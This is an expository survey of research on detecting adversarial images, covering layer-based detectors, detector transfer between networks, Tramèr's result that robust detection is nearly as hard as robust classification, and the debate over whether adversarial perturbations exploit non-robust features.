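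Across six classifiers and seven attacks, Layer Regression averaged an AUROC of 0.982 on ImageNet and 0.970 on CIFAR-100, and it took 0.4 milliseconds per image. The best of seven other defences averaged 0.893 and 0.765. Five of those seven were methods for cleaning up an image, which Mumcu and Yilmaz turned into detectors by checking whether cleaning changed the label. The seven did not include the Mahalanobis detector, so the comparison doesn't settle whether predicting one layer from others works better than measuring distances within each. The clean test images were limited to those the classifier labelled correctly, so the results don't show how often its ordinary mistakes would trigger the detector. Mumcu and Yilmaz leave attacks that target both the classifier and the detector to future work.

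The same method detected attacks on a speech recogniser with an average AUROC of 0.99. The transcript of one attacked recording had a word error rate of 0.4, lower than the 0.5 for one of the clean recordings, so someone comparing the two transcripts would have suspected the clean one. But the attacked recording had a prediction error of 1.6, compared with 0.13 for the clean one.

Mumcu and Yilmaz offer a proof that an attack changes the last layer more than the first, but it is less convincing than their measurements because activations in different layers have no common scale. In many networks, multiplying a layer's activations by 1,000 and dividing the weights that receive them by 1,000 would leave every label and confidence the same. Doing this to the first layer could make its change larger than the last layer's. The measurements, made on a ResNet, avoid this problem by dividing each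 change by the size of the activations, and they support the claim.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured where the growth takes place. They ran pairs of images through a network, each consisting of a clean image and an altered copy. At each layer k, they computed d_k, the squared change in the activations divided by the number of activations. They then computed the growth from one layer to the next:

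A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Harmless changes to the images set a normal limit for growth at each step.

Across 12 combinations of data set and network, growth exceeded the limit in at least one step for an average of 87.5% of the attacked pairs, compared with 3.6% of the harmless ones. For attacked pairs, the largest A_k averaged 70% of the sum of all the A_k values, as it would if growth over four steps were 1, 1, 7 and 1. The effect of an attack therefore tends to grow in one or two jumps. This fits the finding that Layer Regression works well with fairly early layers, which may come before the main jump.

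The 87.5% is not a detection rate, because the measurement needs the clean original. The detector that Yun and colleagues built combines two scores that stand in for this comparison:

- Recovery testing is roughly Layer Regression in reverse. Small networks, trained on clean images, reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The score takes account of the average size of the reconstruction errors and of how far they are concentrated in a few layers.
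- Logit-layer testing covers the final step, which has no later layer to reconstruct from. The detector applies slight transformations to the image, having learned on clean images which ones alter the hidden activations but leave the output stable. The score is high if the output changes a lot compared with the hidden activations.

The detector measures how many standard deviations each score is from the norm for clean inputs, then squares the two results and adds them. Squaring makes an unusually low score count as suspicious too. Yun and colleagues report strong detection of standard attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their detector also works without the large outside model that one competing method needs. In their comparison, that model had almost 12 times as many parameters as the classifier it protected.

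The threshold is set using a separate group of clean images. For n images and a target false positive rate of α, the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, and the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and a target of 1%, this is the 990th score. If attacks are rare, a target of 0.1% would be more useful, but the threshold would then be the highest of the 999 scores and would depend on a single image.

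### Whether a better description of the network helps

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different activations, because a layer can be rescaled without affecting the output. This is a reason to doubt that activations are the right thing to measure. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) studies an alternative, the knowledge matrix, which doesn't change when the hidden units are rescaled or reordered. It has a row for each class and a column for each number in the input, plus a last column for the constants that the units add to their sums. Each entry is the contribution of one input number, or of the constants, to the logit of one class, and each row adds up to that logit.

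Earlier work had proposed the knowledge matrix as a basis for detecting adversarial inputs. Armenta tested this on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, using 16 attacks. He fitted six standard detectors on clean images, using as input the activations of the last hidden layer, the activations of all hidden layers or the knowledge matrix. With the best of the six detectors for each attack, the AUROC averaged 0.918 for the last hidden layer and 0.798 for the matrix, and the last hidden layer did better on every attack. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, which he included as a baseline, scored 0.937.

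Its lead over the last hidden layer is small. The original version of the Mahalanobis detector learns its layer weights from attacked images, and the six standard detectors did not have such images. The comparison covers only one network and one data set, and Armenta notes that only the finished tables remain, not the files used to compute the averages. The gap between activations and the knowledge matrix is much wider, and he withdraws the claim that the matrix is useful for detection.

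Armenta points out that the theory doesn't imply that the matrix should separate clean from adversarial images well. Its advantage is in comparing different networks, but a detector normally monitors one network with fixed weights. Rescaling doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance anyway, because multiplying an activation by 1,000 changes the covariance matrix to match.

The matrix may also contain too much irrelevant variation. When Armenta reduced the hidden layer and the matrix to their 16 main directions and applied a Mahalanobis detector, the AUROC was 0.925 for the hidden layer and 0.817 for the matrix. As he restored more directions, up to 512, the matrix's score fell steadily to 0.590. This would be expected if most of the extra directions carried ordinary variation between images, which obscures the signal, as in the 512-direction calculation above.

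### Moving a detector to another network

Activations depend on the particular network, so when the owner of a classifier replaces it, a detector fitted to the old network's activations receives numbers that mean something else. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested this in *GraphRectify* by replacing an 18-layer ResNet with a 34-layer one, a 34-layer ResNet with an 18-layer one, and an 18-layer ResNet with MobileNetV2, which has a different design. When they reused the old detector without adapting it, the AUROC averaged 0.299, which is worse than guessing.

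Part of this failure comes from the test itself. Where the two networks' layers differed in width, the test passed the new network's activations to the old detector through random weights, and with MobileNetV2 the AUROC was 0.141. But the two ResNets have matching widths at the points the detector uses, and the AUROC was still below chance, at 0.444 in one direction and 0.311 in the other.

The paper's own method, GraphRectify, keeps part of the old detector when the classifier changes. It averages the activations at each of four points in the classifier and converts each result into a vector of 128 numbers. A small second network processes these four vectors and the similarities between them as a graph. (NeuroTrace, a detector described in a later section, also builds a graph, but from the computation inside the classifier.) For a new classifier, GraphRectify reuses the second network unchanged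 and learns a new conversion from activations to vectors. It also learns a small correction to each new vector, using the old classifier's vector for the same image as a guide, so the old classifier must keep running alongside the new one. This adds computation to every check.

GraphRectify reached an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The gain was largest on house numbers, where the averages were 0.938 and 0.819. With only 1% of the available images, however, the detector trained from scratch did better, at 0.789 compared with 0.764 for GraphRectify.

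These figures come from a harder test than those of Lee and colleagues, because every attack was designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. GraphRectify was trained only on ordinary PGD attacks. Its AUROC was 0.874 against a version of PGD that also targeted the detector. It scored higher against a longer relative of PGD (0.912) and an attack in the style of Carlini-Wagner (0.885), but lower against a one-step attack (0.836), so the unfamiliar attacks were not consistently harder than the familiar one. However, the attacks were closely related. They all used gradients, changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and gave the two goals equal weight. An attacker who tried several weightings might find a more effective one.

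At its standard threshold, GraphRectify labelled only 70.8% of images correctly. Its AUROC of 0.877 suggests that a different threshold would do better, so an owner who replaces a classifier should probably recalibrate the threshold on clean images as well as adapt the detector.

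## Fourteen published detectors checked against a theorem

Most of the detection rates in the last two sections come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. These rates don't show whether the differences inside the network occur with adversarial images in general or only with those made without trying to hide the attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They began with the easiest case for a defender, an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but used a stronger attack than several of the papers had. Two of the detectors use a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. On MNIST, these two caught 98.5% and 98% of attacked digits. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacked images meant also flagging 40% of clean ones.

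Detectors that examine hidden layers also did worse than their makers had reported. One caught 99% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images made with simple attacks but only 81% of those made with the stronger attack, and it wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. Another flags an image when few clean images have similar activations. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image's activations were in a denser region than the original's 80% of the time, which made the attacked image look less suspicious than the clean one.

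One detector relied on a signal that came from the data set. It looks for unusual variation in the directions in which clean images hardly vary, and on MNIST it works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner traced this to pixels at the edges of the images, which are almost always zero in clean digits. Typical attacks make some of them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

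Detection was sometimes easier on photographs than on digits. A detector that switches off random units and measures how much the output varies caught 75% of attacked MNIST digits and 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. But all ten detectors failed against attackers who knew about them, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers had been wrong to believe certain properties were intrinsic to adversarial examples.

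The failure of ten detectors doesn't prove that every detector will fail, but Tramèr (2022) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, turn it into a robust classifier, which researchers have found very hard to build.

### What counts as a robust detector

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as a single system that either gives an image a label or rejects it. He defines three error rates:

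- The risk of a system is the share of clean images that it mislabels or rejects.
- The robust risk of an ordinary classifier at distance ε is the share of clean images x for which it mislabels at least one image within ε of x, counting x itself.
- The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of clean images x for which the system either mislabels or rejects x, or gives a wrong label to at least one image within ε of x.

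Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk. The system may reject altered images but not clean ones, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The last two definitions concern the worst image within reach, even if no known attack would find it.

### How to turn a detector into a classifier

Suppose that a detector has risk α on clean images and robust risk β at distance ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier with risk at most α on clean images and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. Given an image x̂, which someone may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

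1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, choose a label at random.

An invented one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Images lie along a line, with a clean photograph of a cat at 0 and distances in units of 1/255. The detector labels everything up to 3 "cat", rejects everything from 3 to 9 and labels everything beyond 9 "dog". It is robust at a distance of 8, because it labels no image that close to the photograph "dog". If an attacker moves the photograph to 4, the detector rejects it. The new classifier then searches within a distance of 4, from 0 to 8, where every image the detector accepts is labeled "cat", so it answers correctly. If the attacker moves the photograph to 6, the search runs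 from 2 to 10 and may find an image labeled "dog".

The proof works backwards from a mistake. Suppose that the new classifier gives the wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x. There are three ways this can happen:

1. The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector isn't robust on x.
2. The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an image x′ that the detector accepts but mislabels. The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′, so x′ is within ε of x. Again, the detector isn't robust on x.
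3. The detector rejected x̂ and every image in the search, so the classifier guessed. But the search included x itself, which means that the detector rejects a clean image, and that counts as a failure too.

The detector therefore fails on every clean image where the classifier fails, so the classifier's robust risk can't be higher than the detector's.

Tramèr points out a parallel with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Suppose someone sends every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. If there is only one error, the receiver can also correct it by choosing the nearest valid message, so 001 becomes 000. With two errors, 000 might arrive as 011, and the nearest valid message would be 111, which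 is wrong. In Tramèr's construction, a clean image corresponds to a valid message and an adversarial image to a message with errors.

The converse also holds. One can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting every image within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. This detector would reject some clean images, and its accuracy on clean images would be only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

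### Why a classifier that nobody can run matters

The new classifier is impractical because it has to search for an accepted image near its input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to nine values within 4/255 of its current one, so an exhaustive search would cover as many as 10^2,931 images. A gradient search would be faster but might miss an accepted image.

Tramèr argues that the result should still surprise anyone who believes in a strong detector. The slow classifier uses the detector as trained and needs no more training data. Evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a shortage of data rather than computing power. The main method for building them is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this can produce networks that withstand the attacks on every training image but not on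 many new images. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation could make classifiers more robust, but he knows of no way to use it for that.

He illustrates the point with two fictitious papers about CIFAR-10. One claims a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, which experts would doubt immediately because the best classifier at the time reached about 79% without extra training data. The other claims a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. This claim is harder to judge, since detection has a reputation for being easy and there are few reliable results to compare it with, but the theorem shows that it implies the first.

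The best classifiers have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers published between 2018 and 2024, all from RobustBench, a public ranking in which every entry faces the same strong set of attacks. The ranking uses a limit of 8/255, not 4/255. Its best classifier has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and labels 93.6% of clean images correctly. A tighter limit can only make attacks harder, so the same classifier's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those two figures. A claim of 90% detection at 8/255 might therefore be less extraordinary today than it was in 2022, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

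### What the fourteen papers implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Few of the papers gave a robust accuracy in his sense, so for most he calculated a lower limit from their other figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − (false positive rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate)

A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for example, had a false positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19%, with a classifier error rate of 5%. These rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at half the distance.

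For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. The exceptions were the noise test of Roth and colleagues and a detector by Jha and colleagues (2019) that uses attributions (scores for how much each part of an image contributed to its label). The table shows these two and five of the others, including LID, feature squeezing, and a detector by Miller and colleagues (2019).

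| Detector | Data set | Distance ε | Robust accuracy implied by the paper | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 in total | at least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 in total | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in total | at least 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per number | at least 81% | 59% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | at least 66% | 79% |
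| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 in total | at least 67% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 per number | at least 30% | 55% |

The gap varies widely. One of the 12, an ImageNet detector, exceeded the best classifier by only two percentage points, 7% to 5%. But some of the claims would still be remarkable now. The results for the Mahalanobis detector imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while none of the 98 classifiers in Bunzel's analysis reaches 76% even at 8/255.

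Most of the papers had tested only a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. A researcher could fairly reply that their paper claimed only to catch four particular attacks. Tramèr objects when a paper goes further and concludes from such tests that its detector is robust against all attacks.

An evaluation that uses an adaptive attack can still overstate robustness if the attack is weak. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack and, on MNIST, allowed perturbations of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often replace a 3 with a genuine 7, and no detector could detect the change. At half that distance, the published results implied a robust accuracy of at least 74%, but the best classifier's was 0%.

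The noise test may have passed the check because Roth and colleagues had included an attack that took the noise into account. But passing the check doesn't show that a result is right, since later work found flaws in the noise test.

Some defences come with a mathematical proof of how many images they protect, so nobody has to guess how strong the worst attack is. For these defences, the results for detectors and classifiers match almost exactly as the theorem would suggest. On CIFAR-10, a classifier by Zhang and colleagues has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues has 37% at 8/255. When both distances double, the figures are 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector. Tramèr considers this supporting evidence only, because extra computation could plausibly improve proofs of robustness even if it can't improve robustness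 itself.

### What the theorem leaves open

Signals from non-adaptive attacks can be useful despite the theorem. Suppose a detector catches every image made with today's attack software, but every photograph has one nearby image that the detector accepts with the wrong label. Its robust accuracy would be zero, but it would still stop everyone who uses that software.

The proof also requires a measure of distance in which going from x to x′ directly is never longer than going through x̂. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, a visible sticker that fools the network, by counting the adjoining pixels it covers. That measure doesn't have this property, so Tramèr's result doesn't apply to patches.

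The largest gap is computing power. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, accept that detection and classification are equally hard if computation is ignored, but they study attackers and defenders with limited computing power. Their attacker may also submit any input, not just a slightly altered one, so Tramèr's proof doesn't carry over. They prove instead that every classification task a computer can learn has either a defence that holds against all much weaker attackers or an attack that fools all much weaker defenders, where "much weaker" means having roughly the square root of the other side's computing power.

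Their proof doesn't extend to tasks such as writing text, because the defence flags an input when two systems disagree about it, and disagreement is a sign of error only if there is a single correct answer.

### Recent detectors under adaptive attack

More recent papers often include an attacker who targets the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network on images designed to fool both it and the classifier. Their detector rejects an image when the second network gives the classifier's label too little probability. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the detector missed 57.2% of the successful attack images and rejected 5.6% of clean images. Two attacks that weren't used in training did about equally well against it.

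More than half of the attacks got through, but the older kinds of detector did far worse. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four of these directly, including one that uses confidence and one that uses a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and 98% to 100% of the attack images got past them. The simplified Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC below 0.01, far worse than guessing. It ignores correlations between units, so this result doesn't test a detector that uses the full Mahalanobis distance.

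This claim is consistent with the theorem. The classifier's error rate was 7.0%, so Tramèr's formula gives a robust accuracy of at least 100% − (5.6% + 57.2% + 7.0%), or about 30%. At least 96% of the attacks fooled the classifier, and 57% of those images also got past the detector, so at most about 42% of all test images were protected. The theorem therefore implies a classifier with 30% to 42% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that was possible in 2022.

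The usual reason for using a detector instead of a robust classifier is better accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. But the best robust classifier, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% on adversarial images at 8/255, beats the classifier and detector in *Learning to Verify* on both measures. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the robust classifier is a much larger network.

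The detector did worse when the attacker was limited by the total length of the perturbation instead of by the change to each number. With a total length of up to 3.0, 95.6% of attack images got past it on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN's house numbers, but only 37.6% on STL-10, which has larger photographs. Image size probably explains part of the difference. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8/255 gives a total length of about 1.7, so the new attack could make much larger perturbations than any in the detector's training. The same change to an STL-10 image at the standard 96 by 96 pixels gives a total length of about 5.2, which is above the new attack's limit.

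Other recent results are harder to compare with the theorem. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that uses networks trained on images and their captions. Its AUROC for Carlini-Wagner attacks on STL-10 ranges from 0.921 to 0.997, and the paper also includes an evaluation against attacks aimed at the detector. But Tramèr couldn't derive a useful limit from an AUROC alone, because that number doesn't give the false positive and miss rates at any one threshold. The same applies to the AUROC for GraphRectify, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested with attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector.

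*USAD* (2026) lies outside the theorem for another reason, because it computes its statistic for a whole set of images and Tramèr's definitions concern single images. In its adaptive test, the attacker can see both the classifier and the detector, and alters all the images together to increase the classifier's error while lowering the statistic. The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined included an earlier one that also tested whole sets of images. It couldn't tell attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, even with a set of 10,000 and an attacker who wasn't trying to evade it.

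### Whether any difference is intrinsic

Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that their detector has learned something that different attacks have in common, since it performed about equally well against three of them. The evidence for this is weak, because all three attacks used gradients to target the same two networks within the same perturbation limit of 8/255, and most of their images got through.

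During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far made some of the attack images imitate the activations of clean images of the target class, expecting this to produce a better detector. But on CIFAR-10 the detector did better without this step, and the share of attack images that got past it fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. The important step was training against an attacker who targeted the detector. In an experiment without that training, 99.8% of attack images got past.

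Every successful attack makes the network's label wrong, and no attacker can remove that difference. Tramèr assumes that small perturbations don't fool people, so a person who labeled each image and compared their label with the network's would catch every successful attack of this kind. But a program that did the same would have to be a robust classifier itself. Carlini and Wagner's conclusion therefore holds for the signals they tested, which are by-products of an attack that a detector can measure without knowing what the picture shows.

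In some artificial tasks, no efficient detector can reliably tell even whether the classifier's label is wrong. Gluch and colleagues describe one in which each clean input contains a visible 0 or 1 and an encrypted copy of the same digit. The correct label is that digit, so a classifier that learns to read the visible one is always right on clean inputs. An attacker can encrypt the correct digit and display a 0 or 1 chosen at random, which makes the classifier wrong half the time. Anyone with the key could decrypt the digit and see any mismatch, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient detector without the key can do noticeably better than guessing.

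## An image set whose labels look wrong to people

An adversarial perturbation looks like faint noise to a person, and many early explanations attributed its effect to a fault in the network, such as overfitting to its training images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that perturbations contain patterns that help predict the label but that people don't perceive. To test this, they trained a network on images whose labels look wrong to a person, then checked whether it could label ordinary photographs.

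### The relabelling experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one in the list, so that cats become deer and dogs become frogs.
3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of PGD so that the network assigns it to the target class. The perturbation has a total length of at most 0.5, or about 2/255 per number if it is spread evenly.
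4. Label the perturbed image with its target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on part of ImageNet that they had grouped into nine broad classes. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
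| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed labels led to lower accuracy than the random ones, but they are stronger evidence that networks can learn from the perturbations. They follow a rule that a person could discover. For example, every image that looks like a cat has the label "deer". A network that learned this rule perfectly would mislabel every ordinary test image. The new network followed the rule for only 16.2% of test images and gave the correct label for 43.7%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects.

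As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which seldom changes its label under such a small perturbation. A new network trained on the resulting fixed-label set gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and followed the visible rule for 65.5%. The ordinary network's perturbations must therefore have contained something that these lacked.

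### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. E is the average over the data, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
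- A useful feature is robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. The minimum is over every permitted perturbation δ, so the feature still tends to have the right sign after the worst change an attacker can make.

A useful feature that fails the second condition, even with γ = 0, is a non-robust feature.

Suppose two patterns distinguish dogs (+1) from cats (−1). The strength of a bold pattern averages 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. A faint pattern is ten times weaker, averaging 0.03 and −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01. After scaling, the average of y · f(x), the label times the pattern's strength, is 0.95 for both, so they are equally useful. If an attacker shifts either pattern by 0.05 toward the wrong class, the average falls to 0.79 for the bold pattern and to −0.63 for the faint one, which now indicates the wrong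 class.

Ordinary training rewards a network for accuracy, whether or not it relies on the bold pattern. A person looking at the photographs might see only that pattern.

The example also relates to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to the normal variation in its direction. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix and proved that vulnerability comes from the mismatch between this distance and the ordinary distance that limits the attacker. For a fixed total variance, an attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. A direction with little variation can give a classifier a precise clue, but a small perturbation along that direction is enough to reverse the clue.

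### Evidence that a reviewer cannot see

The new network could label ordinary photographs only if they contained some of the patterns it had learned from the perturbations. So an attack that changes a network's label from "cat" to "deer" adds a pattern that occurs more often in clean photographs of deer. Two networks may learn the same patterns, which would also explain why adversarial images made for one often fool the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-label set. The original network's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that learned the most from that set.

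Reviewers can also misread a network's response to a clean image. When a network correctly labels a clean photograph "cat", the label may rest partly on a pattern that the reviewer can't see, though the reviewer may assume that the network recognised the ears and whiskers. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on such patterns.

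Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment with random target labels on five sets of small medical images. A network trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% on one set, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia set, where guessing would give 50%. (These figures are averages over the classes, so common classes don't dominate.)

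Avoiding non-robust features lowers a network's accuracy on undegraded images. On the first of these sets, an ordinary network reached 88.55%, compared with 76.08% for an adversarially trained one, which relies mainly on robust features. But when the images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. A physician therefore has a practical reason to distrust a label based on invisible patterns, because a change of equipment or file format might destroy them. Mouton and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether physicians would prefer the more accurate network or the more stable one.

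### Other explanations for the accuracy

An attack might also shift visible features very slightly toward the target class. With random labels, the visible animals carry no information about the label, so even a faint shift could help a new network. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training a simple classifier that could use only ten features with proven robustness. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-label set.

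Robust features therefore explain part of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for random labels, and the share might have been larger with a more complex classifier. They don't seem to explain the 43.7% for fixed labels. Robust features may also explain part of the results of Mouton and colleagues, who used random targets.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar result without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, collected the 18,768 training images that it still got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Wallace argues that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, and that the earlier experiment with perturbed images is a special case of this leakage.

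In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, reply that the leaked information consists of useful features, as they had claimed. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on a green background a frog. A new network could learn the association from that mistake and use it to recognise real frogs.

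That answers the objection, but it also shows that learning from wrong labels doesn't prove the useful patterns are invisible, since anyone can see a green background. The evidence that they are invisible comes from the small size of the perturbations and from the fixed-label results, where the visible content pointed to the wrong answer.

### Whether the features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a feature should count as truly useful only if it helps networks that learn in different ways. They compared ordinary training on labelled images with three methods that don't use labels:

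- In contrastive learning, a network learns to match different versions of the same image.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in missing parts of an image.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

They built their non-robust training set with another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. The procedure alters an unrelated image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network match those of a chosen image, then gives the altered image the chosen image's label. They built the robust set the same way, but with an adversarially trained network. After training a network on each set, they fitted a simple classifier to its activations and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy for ordinary images.

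On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well for training with labels but much worse for the other methods. Similarly, adversarial images transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training.

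They extracted these features from a network trained with labels, which might favour that way of training. But they also extracted non-robust features from networks trained by the other three methods, and these transferred poorly too.

The result is evidence against the idea that non-robust features reveal something important about dogs or deer that any good learner would discover. But it doesn't help someone reviewing an ordinary classifier, because most classifiers are trained with labels and can still use these features as shortcuts.

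Cleaning the training images may not solve the reviewer's problem either. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on their robust set produced a network with some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at a limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. Their explanation is that robust features can be made up of many non-robust ones, so a network can learn non-robust features from images that were meant to contain only robust ones.

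### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial images don't seem to contain any useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019) made such images in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by changing the attack to push one CIFAR-10 network towards the target class while keeping ten others on the correct label. The images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave them the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD images. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, a network trained on the new images labelled 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images.

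Ilyas and colleagues accept this result. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial vulnerability.

Crawford and colleagues call adversarial images that don't rely on such features adversarial bugs, and describe them as blind spots of one particular trained network. To find them, they train four more networks with the same design and training method but different random starting weights. They then compare the average output of the four, written F, for the original image x and the adversarial image x′:

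score = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / r

JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor r is the average distance between the outputs for two clean images, one from the original class and one from the target class.

Suppose the outputs for a clean cat and a clean deer are typically 0.8 apart. If an attack on a cat image moves the four networks' average output by 0.72, the score is 0.9, because the output has moved 90% of the typical distance between a cat and a deer. If the output moves by 0.04, the score is 0.05, and the attack has probably exploited a quirk of the network it targeted.

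The method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn mostly the same features. If only the attacked network had learned a useful pattern, an image exploiting it would look like a bug. Crawford and colleagues also think most adversarial images lie on a spectrum between the two types.

When tested with the random changes used in training (flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts), images from an ordinary PGD attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and reverted to the original label 85.7% of the time.

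The mix of types depends on perturbation size. The table shows the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, meaning they were close to pure bugs.

| Perturbation limit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | 24.5% |
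| 32/255 | not given | 3.5% |

A very small perturbation is often enough to exploit a quirk, while changing a useful pattern usually takes a larger one. Adversarial training increases the size of the perturbation needed for both.

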